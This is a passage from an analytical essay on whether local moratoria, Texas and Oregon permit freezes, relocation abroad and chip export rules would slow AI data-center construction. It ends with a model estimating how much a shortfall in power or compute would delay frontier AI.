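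Permit delays have still held up some large projects. The cloud company Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400 MW gas plant at the New Jersey data center where it is already behind schedule. Nebius must deliver computing capacity from the site to Microsoft in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant. SemiAnalysis reports that Nebius, like the developer of Project Jupiter, switched to fuel cells after permit delays.

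### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-known on-site plants belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In June 2024, xAI began bringing truck-mounted gas generators to Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the first chips there were running by early September. Thomas estimates that the same data center would have opened in 2031 if it had been in Virginia and had waited for a grid connection. To avoid the wait for new equipment from manufacturers, xAI rented 16 MW turbines that a crew can install in weeks, along with 34 smaller engines.

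The company also started before it had an air permit. Local health officials accepted that turbines staying in one place for less than a year were temporary and didn't need a permit, under an exemption normally meant for portable engines. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines at the site from the air, though xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. In June, the NAACP, a civil-rights organization represented by the law center, gave formal notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. The county granted the permit for the 15 turbines in July.

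For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis. Pandey and colleagues admire this as a new approach to choosing sites, because a developer near a border can use whichever state issues a permit first. The AI Now Institute, which cites the move in its case for a national pause, notes that the Memphis residents who objected still breathe the air from Southaven. Mississippi allowed temporary turbines to run without a permit. The NAACP gave notice of a second lawsuit in February 2026, and in March the state approved a permit for 41 turbines.

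In January 2026, during the dispute, the EPA relaxed pollution limits for temporary turbines but declined to treat them as portable engines that need no permit. A company that copied xAI's approach today would have a weaker legal argument. The EPA has also said it wants to let developers build the non-polluting parts of a plant before they have an air permit, so a slow permit would delay them less.

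The objections had not stopped the turbines by mid-2026. Cleanview's satellite images show nearly 60 of them across the two sites, with foundations for many more. Their 1,498 MW made up three quarters of all on-site power at American data centers. The objections helped bring the turbines under permits, but only long after xAI had the computing power it wanted.

### The Texas audit and freeze

Texas has the most planned on-site power of any state and nearly 30 percent of the data-center capacity forecast for 2028. In the summer and fall of 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped grid connections, then environmental permits.

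On August 3, Abbott ordered the state's electricity regulators to stop approving new data-center connections until they had audited every project waiting for one. The audit covered each project's ownership, expected tax breaks, water use, effects on neighbors, and reliance on the grid or its own generators, according to the law firm Linklaters. The order did not affect data centers already operating. BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. The delayed load is nearly three times what SemiAnalysis expects Texas to add in 2028, so it must include many projects that are years away or will never open.

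A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection could ignore the August order. Abbott closed that gap on September 21 by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data-center projects until the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's water-planning board had finished their audits. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, reports that Abbott wanted the commission to use the audit results in its decisions.

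The commission issues air permits for gas plants and diesel generators, as well as the stormwater permits developers need before they clear and grade a large site. The September order therefore also affected data centers that had never planned to generate their own power, since nearly all large ones keep diesel generators for blackouts.

### Thirty-five actions during the freeze

On October 19, two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, reported that the commission had taken 35 permitting actions for data-center projects since the order. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, lists them:

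- It fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them.
- It approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects.
- It certified emissions estimates for seven.
- It issued public notices for three.

The day after Abbott's order, the commission had also mailed notices of preliminary approval to three large projects, including a self-powered data center in Hubbard.

Abbott's press secretary replied that the freeze covered only the approval of permits, not the work leading up to it, and that "no permits have been approved". That could explain most of the list, but not the 11 stormwater approvals. The commission said on October 20 that it had suspended the stormwater permits the groups complained about, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. The suspension implies that the commission had already issued those permits.

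The next day, the commission shut down its online filing system and required paper applications that its staff could check, as Foxhall (2026) reported in *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*. It probably did this because software had been approving routine stormwater applications without anyone asking whether they were for data centers. To enforce the governor's freeze, someone has to find the data centers among thousands of applications, some of which name only a business park or a power company.

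The length of the delay also depends on whether a freeze stops the processing of applications or only their approval. If engineers keep reviewing an application during a freeze and finish a week after it ends, the developer has lost no time.

### The restart, and Hinojosa's promise of another pause

On November 3, Abbott lost the election to Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Ten days later, his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers would affect communities. The commission restarted permitting on Monday, November 16, ending the eight-week freeze, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026).

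Abbott's September letter had asked for completed audits. When he lifted the freeze, ERCOT had collected answers from 93 percent of 465 projects but had not reported its findings. It will send the full findings to the state's utility commission on December 10, and the commission will discuss them on December 17 (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The environmental regulator can therefore issue permits for a month without the information the freeze was supposed to provide. Public Citizen called on the environmental regulator's commissioners to resign.

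The commission has already granted an air permit for SpaceX's $24 billion data center at Starbase, the company's launch site in South Texas, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026), which credits Politico.

Hinojosa takes office in January and has pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature protects Texans. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she wants laws requiring developers to hire union labor and barring them from using nondisclosure agreements. She would also end their tax incentives and protect household bills, but none of her conditions concerns what AI can do.

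The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027. If Hinojosa halts permits when she takes office and lifts the halt at the end of the session, it will last a little over four months. If she keeps it in place until new laws take effect in late summer, it will last about seven. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues worried about an unbroken freeze of nearly a year, starting in September. Abbott's restart of permitting makes that impossible and gives developers about two months to get permits before a new halt, and the 519 MW project near San Antonio needed 22 days.

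Her moratorium could also miss on-site power if it halted only grid connections, the same gap Abbott left in August. To close that gap, she would need to stop air permits as well.

Oregon's freeze is firmer than Texas's. According to Barkin and colleagues, the state first paused data centers on state land, then on October 9 extended the pause to air and water-discharge permits through July 1, 2027. The air-permit freeze is due to last nearly nine months, more than four times as long as Texas's. Both freezes prevent developers from replacing a missing grid connection with a new gas plant. Texas's shorter freeze could still delay more computing because Oregon has much less planned capacity.

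### What on-site power can get around

| Obstacle | Can on-site power avoid it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No grid connection | Yes, with gas and equipment | Vantage's turbines in Virginia |
| Expensive utility terms | Yes, while the site stays off the grid | AEP Ohio's 12-year payments |
| Power cuts when the grid runs short | Yes | A 2025 Texas law on users above 75 MW |
| Refused rezoning or a local ban | No | Monterey Park's ban |
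| State freeze on air permits | No, unless the plant already has its permit | Texas and Oregon |
| Refused pipeline route | No | Project Jupiter |

A grid refusal alone is therefore unlikely to slow a rich developer close to a gas field by much. Refusals are more effective against many developers at once. If a state the size of Texas stopped all connections for years, there would not be enough turbines for everyone, and the companies at the back of the factory queue would lose the most time. A freeze on air permits works against rich developers too, although fuel cells like Project Jupiter's may weaken it because they pollute too little to need a major permit. Fuel cells still need gas, so blocking a pipeline could delay these projects.

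Climate campaigners have more to lose when a data center is refused a grid connection, because it can turn to dirtier power. In January 2026, Crusoe applied to build a 933 MW gas plant at Goodnight, a Google campus in the Texas Panhandle. The plant would have no grid connection and could emit 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to documents obtained by Cleanview. At full output, that is about 0.55 tons per megawatt-hour. Average American grid electricity and an efficient new gas plant each emit roughly 0.4, so the campus would emit more per megawatt-hour than one on the grid, even if the utility served it from an efficient new gas plant.

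GW Ranch has a permit to emit up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, nearly 5 percent of what Canada emits. Floodlight added up the permits for nine gas plants tied to Texas data centers and got more than 130 million tons. Actual emissions are usually lower than permits allow, and developers will probably never build some of these plants.

A data center's grid power also gets cleaner as the utility adds wind and solar, but power from its own gas plant does not. Some developers, including Vantage, plan to connect to the grid later and keep their turbines for backup, which would limit the damage to a few years. But a utility that keeps refusing connections also keeps those turbines running. A climate group would usually do better to fight the turbines' air permit.

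## Does blocked construction move to other places?

When one American county refuses a data center, the developer can usually build somewhere else, because it is already preparing other sites. Replacing American sites with foreign ones is much harder. If the United States stopped building altogether, other countries could probably replace only a small part of the lost construction in the first two or three years.

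### To the next county

A county moratorium may push data centers into a neighboring area with weaker protections, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*. The best-known example is xAI's move from Memphis into Mississippi. Better evidence is scarce because a developer that loses a vote has little reason to announce that its next site is a replacement. Many developers also pursue several sites at once and expect to drop some, so the county that ends up with the data center might have got one anyway.

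Companies also move planned construction when no one has blocked it. According to *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of OpenAI's sites by the research group Epoch AI, the company planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. If Abilene had passed a moratorium that month, the moratorium would have appeared to cause the change.

Microsoft then joined the developer Crusoe in building on the adjacent 900 MW site. Good sites evidently don't stay empty for long. If neighbors drive off one company but the zoning stays the same, another company can apply to build on the same land.

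### To another state

Developers care more about time than about almost anything else a state controls. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, models a 100 MW American data center worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs the owner about $550 million. Losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million, about as much as a seven-month delay. Pausing permits for a year therefore gives a developer more reason to leave a state than ending its tax breaks does.

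But moving takes time too. By the same paper's estimate, a typical American project needs 24 months from approval to running chips, and before approval the developer must find land and get through planning. A developer with a good site in New York would usually lose less by waiting out a one-year pause than by starting again in Pennsylvania. It has more reason to move if it already owns a suitable site there, or if it expects New York to renew the pause. A short pause should therefore delay more projects than it relocates, while a permanent ban should mostly relocate them.

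Purser, in Asterisk, expects moratoria in Democratic states to shift data centers to conservative places with looser rules. That prediction was safer in spring 2026, before Texas froze permits and Ohio towns began voting for bans. Schrager argues that another state will build whatever the first one refuses, but that depends on how much capacity is refused. Several states could absorb the roughly 1 GW that New York's order may have delayed, but no state could quickly absorb the 18 GW that SemiAnalysis expects Texas to add in 2028.

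### Singapore and Johor

Opponents of moratoria often cite Singapore's pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022. During and after the pause, construction boomed in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore.

Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data-center capacity in 2021, according to *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), a client update from the law firm Rajah & Tann. It added roughly 150 MW a year between 2015 and 2020, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that rate, a three-year pause would have blocked about 450 MW.

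The effect was delayed because companies could finish projects that the government had already approved. The property firm JLL lists three commercial data centers that opened in 2021 and a Google data center that opened in August 2022, and Meta's was due to open in 2023.

Johor's total data-center capacity, including projects in early planning, had passed 1,500 MW by February 2024, with most of the growth in the previous three years, according to the research firm DC Byte (2024). The credit-rating firm Moody's wrote that Malaysia was benefiting directly from Singapore's moratorium, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024). Moody's pointed to land Microsoft had bought in Johor and to about $3 billion the Chinese operator GDS had invested in two data centers there.

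The pause clearly sent some business to Johor, but it can't explain all the growth. Johor's 1,500 MW is more than three times what Singapore would have added at its old rate. According to the property news site EdgeProp, Malaysia's boom gathered pace only at the end of 2022, months after Singapore lifted the pause. ChatGPT appeared at about the same time, and demand for data centers rose almost everywhere. Singapore also kept tight limits after the pause, with a quota of 60 MW a year for new applications, according to EdgeProp. But in 2024 the government announced plans for at least 300 MW more, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*.

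Johor had other attractions. Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) mentions regional agreements on economic cooperation. Johor is also close enough to serve users in Singapore with almost no added delay. Companies that train models don't need to be near their users, so they could have built much farther away.

I think that Singapore lost most of the 450 MW to its neighbors, and that most of the remaining growth in Johor would have happened anyway because Singapore, a small island, never had room for it.

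### Dublin and Amsterdam

The limits on new grid connections around Dublin also took effect slowly, because companies with existing contracts kept building and filling their sites. Official statistics show that data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 21 percent in 2023.

After their year-long pause, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer steered new data centers to particular areas. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest data centers across most of the country, with exceptions for two areas farther north. Google and Microsoft had already built in those two areas, so later growth there is weak evidence that the limits near Amsterdam pushed construction north.

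Projects planned for either city could also go to London, Frankfurt or Paris, where the same companies were already expanding. Grid congestion can push projects elsewhere, just as a legal limit can. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention reports that some developers are turning to Belgium because of the wait for a grid connection in Germany.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021 caused the fastest large migration of computing on record. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked it by estimating each country's share of the hashrate, the total computing power of all miners. They based these estimates on the locations that several large groups of miners reported.

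The hashrate fell 38 percent that month, roughly China's share before the ban (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). Its low was 57 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, on June 27. By December 21 it had risen to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022).

| Share of hashrate, percent | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
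|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| China | About 38 | 0 | 21.1 |

Some of this shift began before the ban. China had 75.5 percent of the world's mining in September 2019, and its share had roughly halved by the time of the ban. American mining was growing faster than the network as a whole in the first half of 2021. The ban sped up a shift that had other causes, and some of the later growth in the United States presumably came from new machines.

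China's reported share of mining rose from zero in August to 22 percent in September. Nobody could have built that many secret mines in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners had never stopped and had hidden their locations by routing their connections through other countries. Even China's powerful government did not fully stop mining within its borders.

A destination can reach the limit of what it can host, as Kazakhstan did with cryptocurrency miners. After a large influx of miners, mining there peaked in October, then fell following repeated power outages and a week-long internet shutdown. The government raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones.

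### Why AI clusters are harder to move

A bitcoin mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, costs several thousand dollars, and uses roughly as much power as a clothes dryer. Each machine works independently and needs only a basic internet connection, so a miner can load thousands into shipping containers and plug them in beside any power plant with spare electricity.

A leading AI cluster has more than 100,000 chips, costs billions of dollars and uses as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It needs very fast networks, and the newest chips need liquid cooling. Few existing buildings anywhere can hold such a cluster. It is also hard to hide from satellites.

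Chips are easy to ship, though, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the cost of building a data center. This equipment usually arrives last, so a developer whose project is blocked early has no chips on the site yet and can send its order to any other building that is ready.

Relocating AI compute depends mostly on how fast other countries can build and power data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary widely. The first phase of OpenAI's Abilene campus took 13 months, while a 100 MW data center in Mumbai began operating six years after the developer bought the land.

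In a ranking of ten countries by how much a data center there would be worth, the United States comes second to the UAE. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. But the countries near the top are close in value. The UAE leads the United States by only 3.5 percent, less than the owner would gain from a 5 percent rise in revenue. The model also assumes a 100 MW data center, and few countries could supply a gigawatt campus as easily.

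### How much the Gulf could take

The Gulf states have money, land and energy, and their governments want AI data centers, but they have built little so far. The six states had 1.055 GW operating in 2026 and about 1.19 GW under construction, according to an industry report in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). The operating capacity would fit in one large American campus. Purser cites a projection that capacity across the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. That increase equals the 2.3 GW that local moratoria had delayed in the United States by October 2026.

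The region's main frontier project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. It had no working capacity as of November 18, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Its latest satellite image is a year old, so these dates are uncertain. The full cluster would have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common measure. That is about a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the world had bought by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

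Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5 GW campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The UAE can direct its state-owned utilities to serve AI first, which shortens the wait for a connection, but it would still have to build the power plants.

War has made the plan harder to carry out. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The UAE will now probably spread the rest of the campus across the country and may put some of it underground, according to Reuters's sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Smaller, scattered sites are safer from missiles but less convenient for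 training AI models. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that insurance against war damage in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive after the fighting began. In their model, a long war would drop the UAE from first place to sixth.

In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW and says the work is on schedule. It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's estimated cost per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 65 MW.

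### Chip export rules

The US government also decides how many advanced chips most countries get. Export agreements reportedly allow G42 or its partner Oracle to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for Stargate UAE, about enough to fill the site's first 200 MW. According to Al Bayan, the builders plan to add 250 MW every quarter after that, which would take about 500,000 of today's chips a year. To keep that pace, they would need a much larger allowance or much more powerful chips.

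The Commerce Department tightened its rules on November 19, 2026, and sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the seller reports them. If Congress stopped data-center construction in the United States but left this rule unchanged, Microsoft could still fill a data center in Johor with chips without a license, while chips for a Malaysian company would require one.

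Data centers that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies also need a license for their chips. The US government wants to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they aren't allowed to buy (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

### Would China take the lead?

China is short of chips, but power would not hold it back. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024.

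Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

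Horinger runs those chips on about 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Stargate UAE should get more than two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

China as a whole is in a similar position. In 2025 it had about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, compared with about 75 percent in the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is especially short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

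China could catch up much faster with foreign chips. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals about a dozen Horingers. But the forecast predates the November rule, which is meant to cut off this supply.

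A construction halt of a year or two would therefore not give China the lead in compute unless Washington also let it have American chips. China is closer to the United States in models than in data centers. Its models trail the best American ones by "several months or more", according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and Chinese developers could close that gap with better methods, even with far fewer chips. A halt with no end date, like the one in the Sanders bill, would also give Huawei time to solve its memory problem.

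### American companies abroad

American companies would gain more than China from building overseas, since they have the money, the chip orders and the exemption from the new licenses. SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 GW of data centers to open worldwide in 2027, about 38 GW of it in the United States. To replace the American share, other countries would have to build about four times as much as they now plan. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

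In the first year or two, American companies could get foreign capacity mainly by outbidding other customers for buildings already under construction. After that, new sites in countries like Canada, Finland and India would begin to open. Foreign construction could go faster than it does today, because makers of turbines and transformers would have equipment to spare after their American customers stopped building.

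Companies would also choose which work to move. Training a model abroad gives more people a chance to steal it. CNAS (2025), a think tank, supports American partnerships with the Gulf states but wants security measures attached. Developers worried about theft could keep their most valuable training runs in existing American data centers and serve more users from abroad. Much of the foreign capacity would then free up American chips for training.

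### Oversight after a move

Purser warns that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from hosting data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that a host government can more easily inspect, tax and negotiate with a company that has spent billions of dollars inside its borders.

Congress could still regulate OpenAI as an American company if its chips were abroad. It could, for example, require OpenAI to test a model before release even if the model was trained in Abu Dhabi. But Congress would lose independent access to the data center. The chips at Stargate UAE probably belong to G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls. American inspectors, and anyone trying to verify a treaty on AI training, would need the UAE government's cooperation.

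The people who now block data centers would lose even more power if construction moved to the United Arab Emirates. A county board in Michigan can refuse a permit, but residents near a project that the Emirati government wants have no comparable power. A move to Finland or Canada would worry an AI-risk advocate less, because both are democracies with working regulators, and either might agree to limits that Congress had rejected.

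### Would an export ban stop the move?

The Sanders bill tries to prevent relocation by banning chip exports to countries without similar laws. This would be much more effective than a construction halt alone. Nvidia designs most of the world's best AI chips, and no foreign supplier could replace it within a few years. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a ban would have to cover chips that never pass through the United States, as existing export controls do.

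Some computing would escape the ban. About a tenth of the world's advanced AI compute was outside the United States and China in 2025, and American companies could rent it, because the bill restricts shipping chips abroad but not using chips already there. Smugglers would also have more to gain, and the government already considers the risk of diversion in Southeast Asia high enough to require licenses there. But smuggling and renting could not supply tens of gigawatts a year.

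The ban would be difficult to keep in place. Nvidia could sell almost nothing abroad, and almost nothing at home except perhaps replacements for chips in existing data centers. Allies would lose access to chips because they had not copied American labor and environmental rules. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which make the chipmaking machines and the chips that the industry depends on, would have good reason to stop cooperating with American controls. Purser also argues that long-lasting controls push countries like China to develop their own chips.

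A narrower ban could avoid some of these problems. Congress could allow exports to any country that limited frontier training and let inspectors in, whatever its rules on unions or electricity bills. Allies could meet that condition within months, and the ban would keep most chips out of places where nobody could check how companies used them.

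## How much would less power delay frontier AI?

The local moratoria in force in October 2026 will probably delay frontier AI by two weeks at most. A long permit freeze in Texas might delay it by a few weeks to a couple of months, and a year-long national halt might delay it by two months to a year. The ranges are wide because AI companies can make up for missing compute in several ways, and nobody knows how fast their models would improve without more of it.

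### From gigawatts to models

Blocking power reduces compute only while power is scarcer than chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips may become the main limit on AI in 2027 and 2028. If chipmakers could fill only 90 percent of new data centers, blocking 6 percent of the data centers would leave no chips idle, because the chips would go into the others.

Frontier developers may still have enough compute even when the total falls short. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

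A frontier lab can outbid these other users. Suppose the five labs use 45 percent of all compute and the total comes in 5 percent below plan. If the labs pay whatever it takes to get their full amount, everyone else gets about 9 percent less than planned. Labs already compete for compute this way. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of that year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

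Outbidding other users for compute will get harder as the labs grow. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Within five years they use about 80 percent. They would then have few other users to outbid, so each lost gigawatt would set frontier AI back more than it does now.

A lab can also change how it uses its compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, according to Epoch AI. With 10 percent less compute overall, it could have kept all its compute for research and training by cutting the amount for serving users by a quarter. It would have lost sales. Demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply, as Sevilla found in *Is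 a compute crunch coming?* But a shortage also lets a lab raise its prices, so it might serve fewer people without losing much revenue.

The final training run of a new model is even easier to protect. Epoch AI found that final runs made up only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab short of compute can therefore finish its next model on time by running fewer experiments, though it will know less about how to train the following one.

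Better chips get more computing out of the same power. OpenAI tripled its data-center power in 2025 and got about four times as much compute. The gain is larger for AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A lab has to install new chips to benefit, so the Sanders bill would eliminate most of the gain if its ban on upgrades covers replacing old chips.

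### A simple model of delay

Suppose AI compute doubles every T months, and a fraction f of the planned total is missing. If growth then continues at the usual rate, developers reach each level of compute later than planned by:

delay = T × log2(1/(1 − f))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. If half the planned compute is missing, one doubling closes the gap, so the delay is one doubling time, T. As an illustration rather than a forecast, if T is 12 months, a 5 percent shortfall would cause a delay of about 0.9 months, and a 30 percent shortfall would cause a delay of about 6 months.

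Compute grows faster than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. With a doubling time (T) of 9 months, a 5 percent shortfall delays AI by 0.7 months and a 30 percent shortfall by 4.6 months. Faster growth shortens the delay because the industry makes up the same shortfall sooner.

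Other measures give an even smaller T. T. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the total stock of AI compute since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled roughly every five months. The 9-month figure is the most recent of the three and the most favorable to people who want to slow AI.

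In the formula, f is a share of all AI compute, not of one year's new data centers. If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 percent of the compute at the end of that year is new, so losing a tenth of the year's new capacity removes about 6 percent of the total.

The table applies this to American compute, using SemiAnalysis's forecasts of new capacity:

| Case | New capacity missing | Share of all compute missing | Delay | Delay if labs make up half the shortfall |
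|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria, 2027 | 2.3 of 38 GW | 4% | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Long Texas freeze, 2028 | 9 of 62 GW | 9% | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| One-year national halt | All | 60% | 12 months | 4.6 months |

The Texas case assumes that half of the state's planned 18 GW does not come online within the year. If none of it did, the delay would be about two and a half months.

The national case assumes that no compute comes online in the United States for a year, which delays compute by exactly a year. But developers could use some foreign capacity. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If American labs could use the world's other new data centers as easily as their own, the delay would be about seven months.

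A lab would have to work hard to make up half the shortfall in a national halt. For example, it could raise its share of the country's compute from 20 to 26 percent and use four fifths of it for research and training instead of three fifths. It would then have about a third less compute for its users than before the halt, while demand kept growing. One or two labs might manage this, but all five could not, because they already use nearly half of the country's compute.

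A local shortfall can also delay one lab much more than the others. OpenAI expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it had planned on 12 GW and lost a 2.4 GW campus, it would have a fifth less power than planned, and the formula gives a delay of almost three months. But if a rival were only a few weeks behind, the rival would take the lead, and frontier AI would be delayed by only those weeks.

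The delays in the table are temporary if the missing data centers open later and the industry returns to its original plan. Restrictions that slow growth for several years would cause a delay that gets longer each year. If compute doubled every year instead of growing 2.5-fold, it would be about three months behind schedule after one year and nearly nine months behind after three.

Growth in compute may slow even without restrictions. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI, once the top labs use most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if total spending more than doubled every year, which would require AI to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Slower growth would make opposition to data centers more effective. A 10 percent shortfall causes a delay of 1.4 months at today's T of 9 months, but it would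 cause a delay of 3.6 months if T rose to 24 months.

### Why the effect comes late

Stopping a data center has no effect on AI until the center would have opened. A typical American project takes about two years from approval to running chips, so a county that refuses one in January 2027 removes compute starting in early 2029. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. The developer then needs time for further training and testing. The first model affected might therefore come out in the middle of 2029, about two and a half years after the vote.

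Blocking a project affects AI development sooner if the project is closer to completion. If a state froze the last permit for a campus due to open in six months, the loss of computing power could affect models within about a year. The Sanders bill would also work faster than a local moratorium, because it would stop campuses already under construction. Installing the chips adds little to the lag. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

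Because of the lag, a zoning vote held now is of almost no use to AI-risk advocates who expect dangerous AI in 2027. It might help those who expect dangerous AI in the 2030s, if local votes are still reducing construction by then.

### How far progress depends on compute

These delays are all in compute, but AI can improve without more compute if developers find better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better methods make the same training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. Combined with 2.5 times as much compute each year, this multiplies effective compute almost ninefold a year.

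If methods kept improving at that rate during a one-year national halt, developers would miss only the year's 2.5-fold growth in chips. They could make that up in about five months at the normal pace of progress, so the 12-month delay in compute would delay AI's abilities by only about that long. The 4.6-month delay would delay them by about two months.

But researchers usually find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues build this into a model of AI's time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Their model has three steps:

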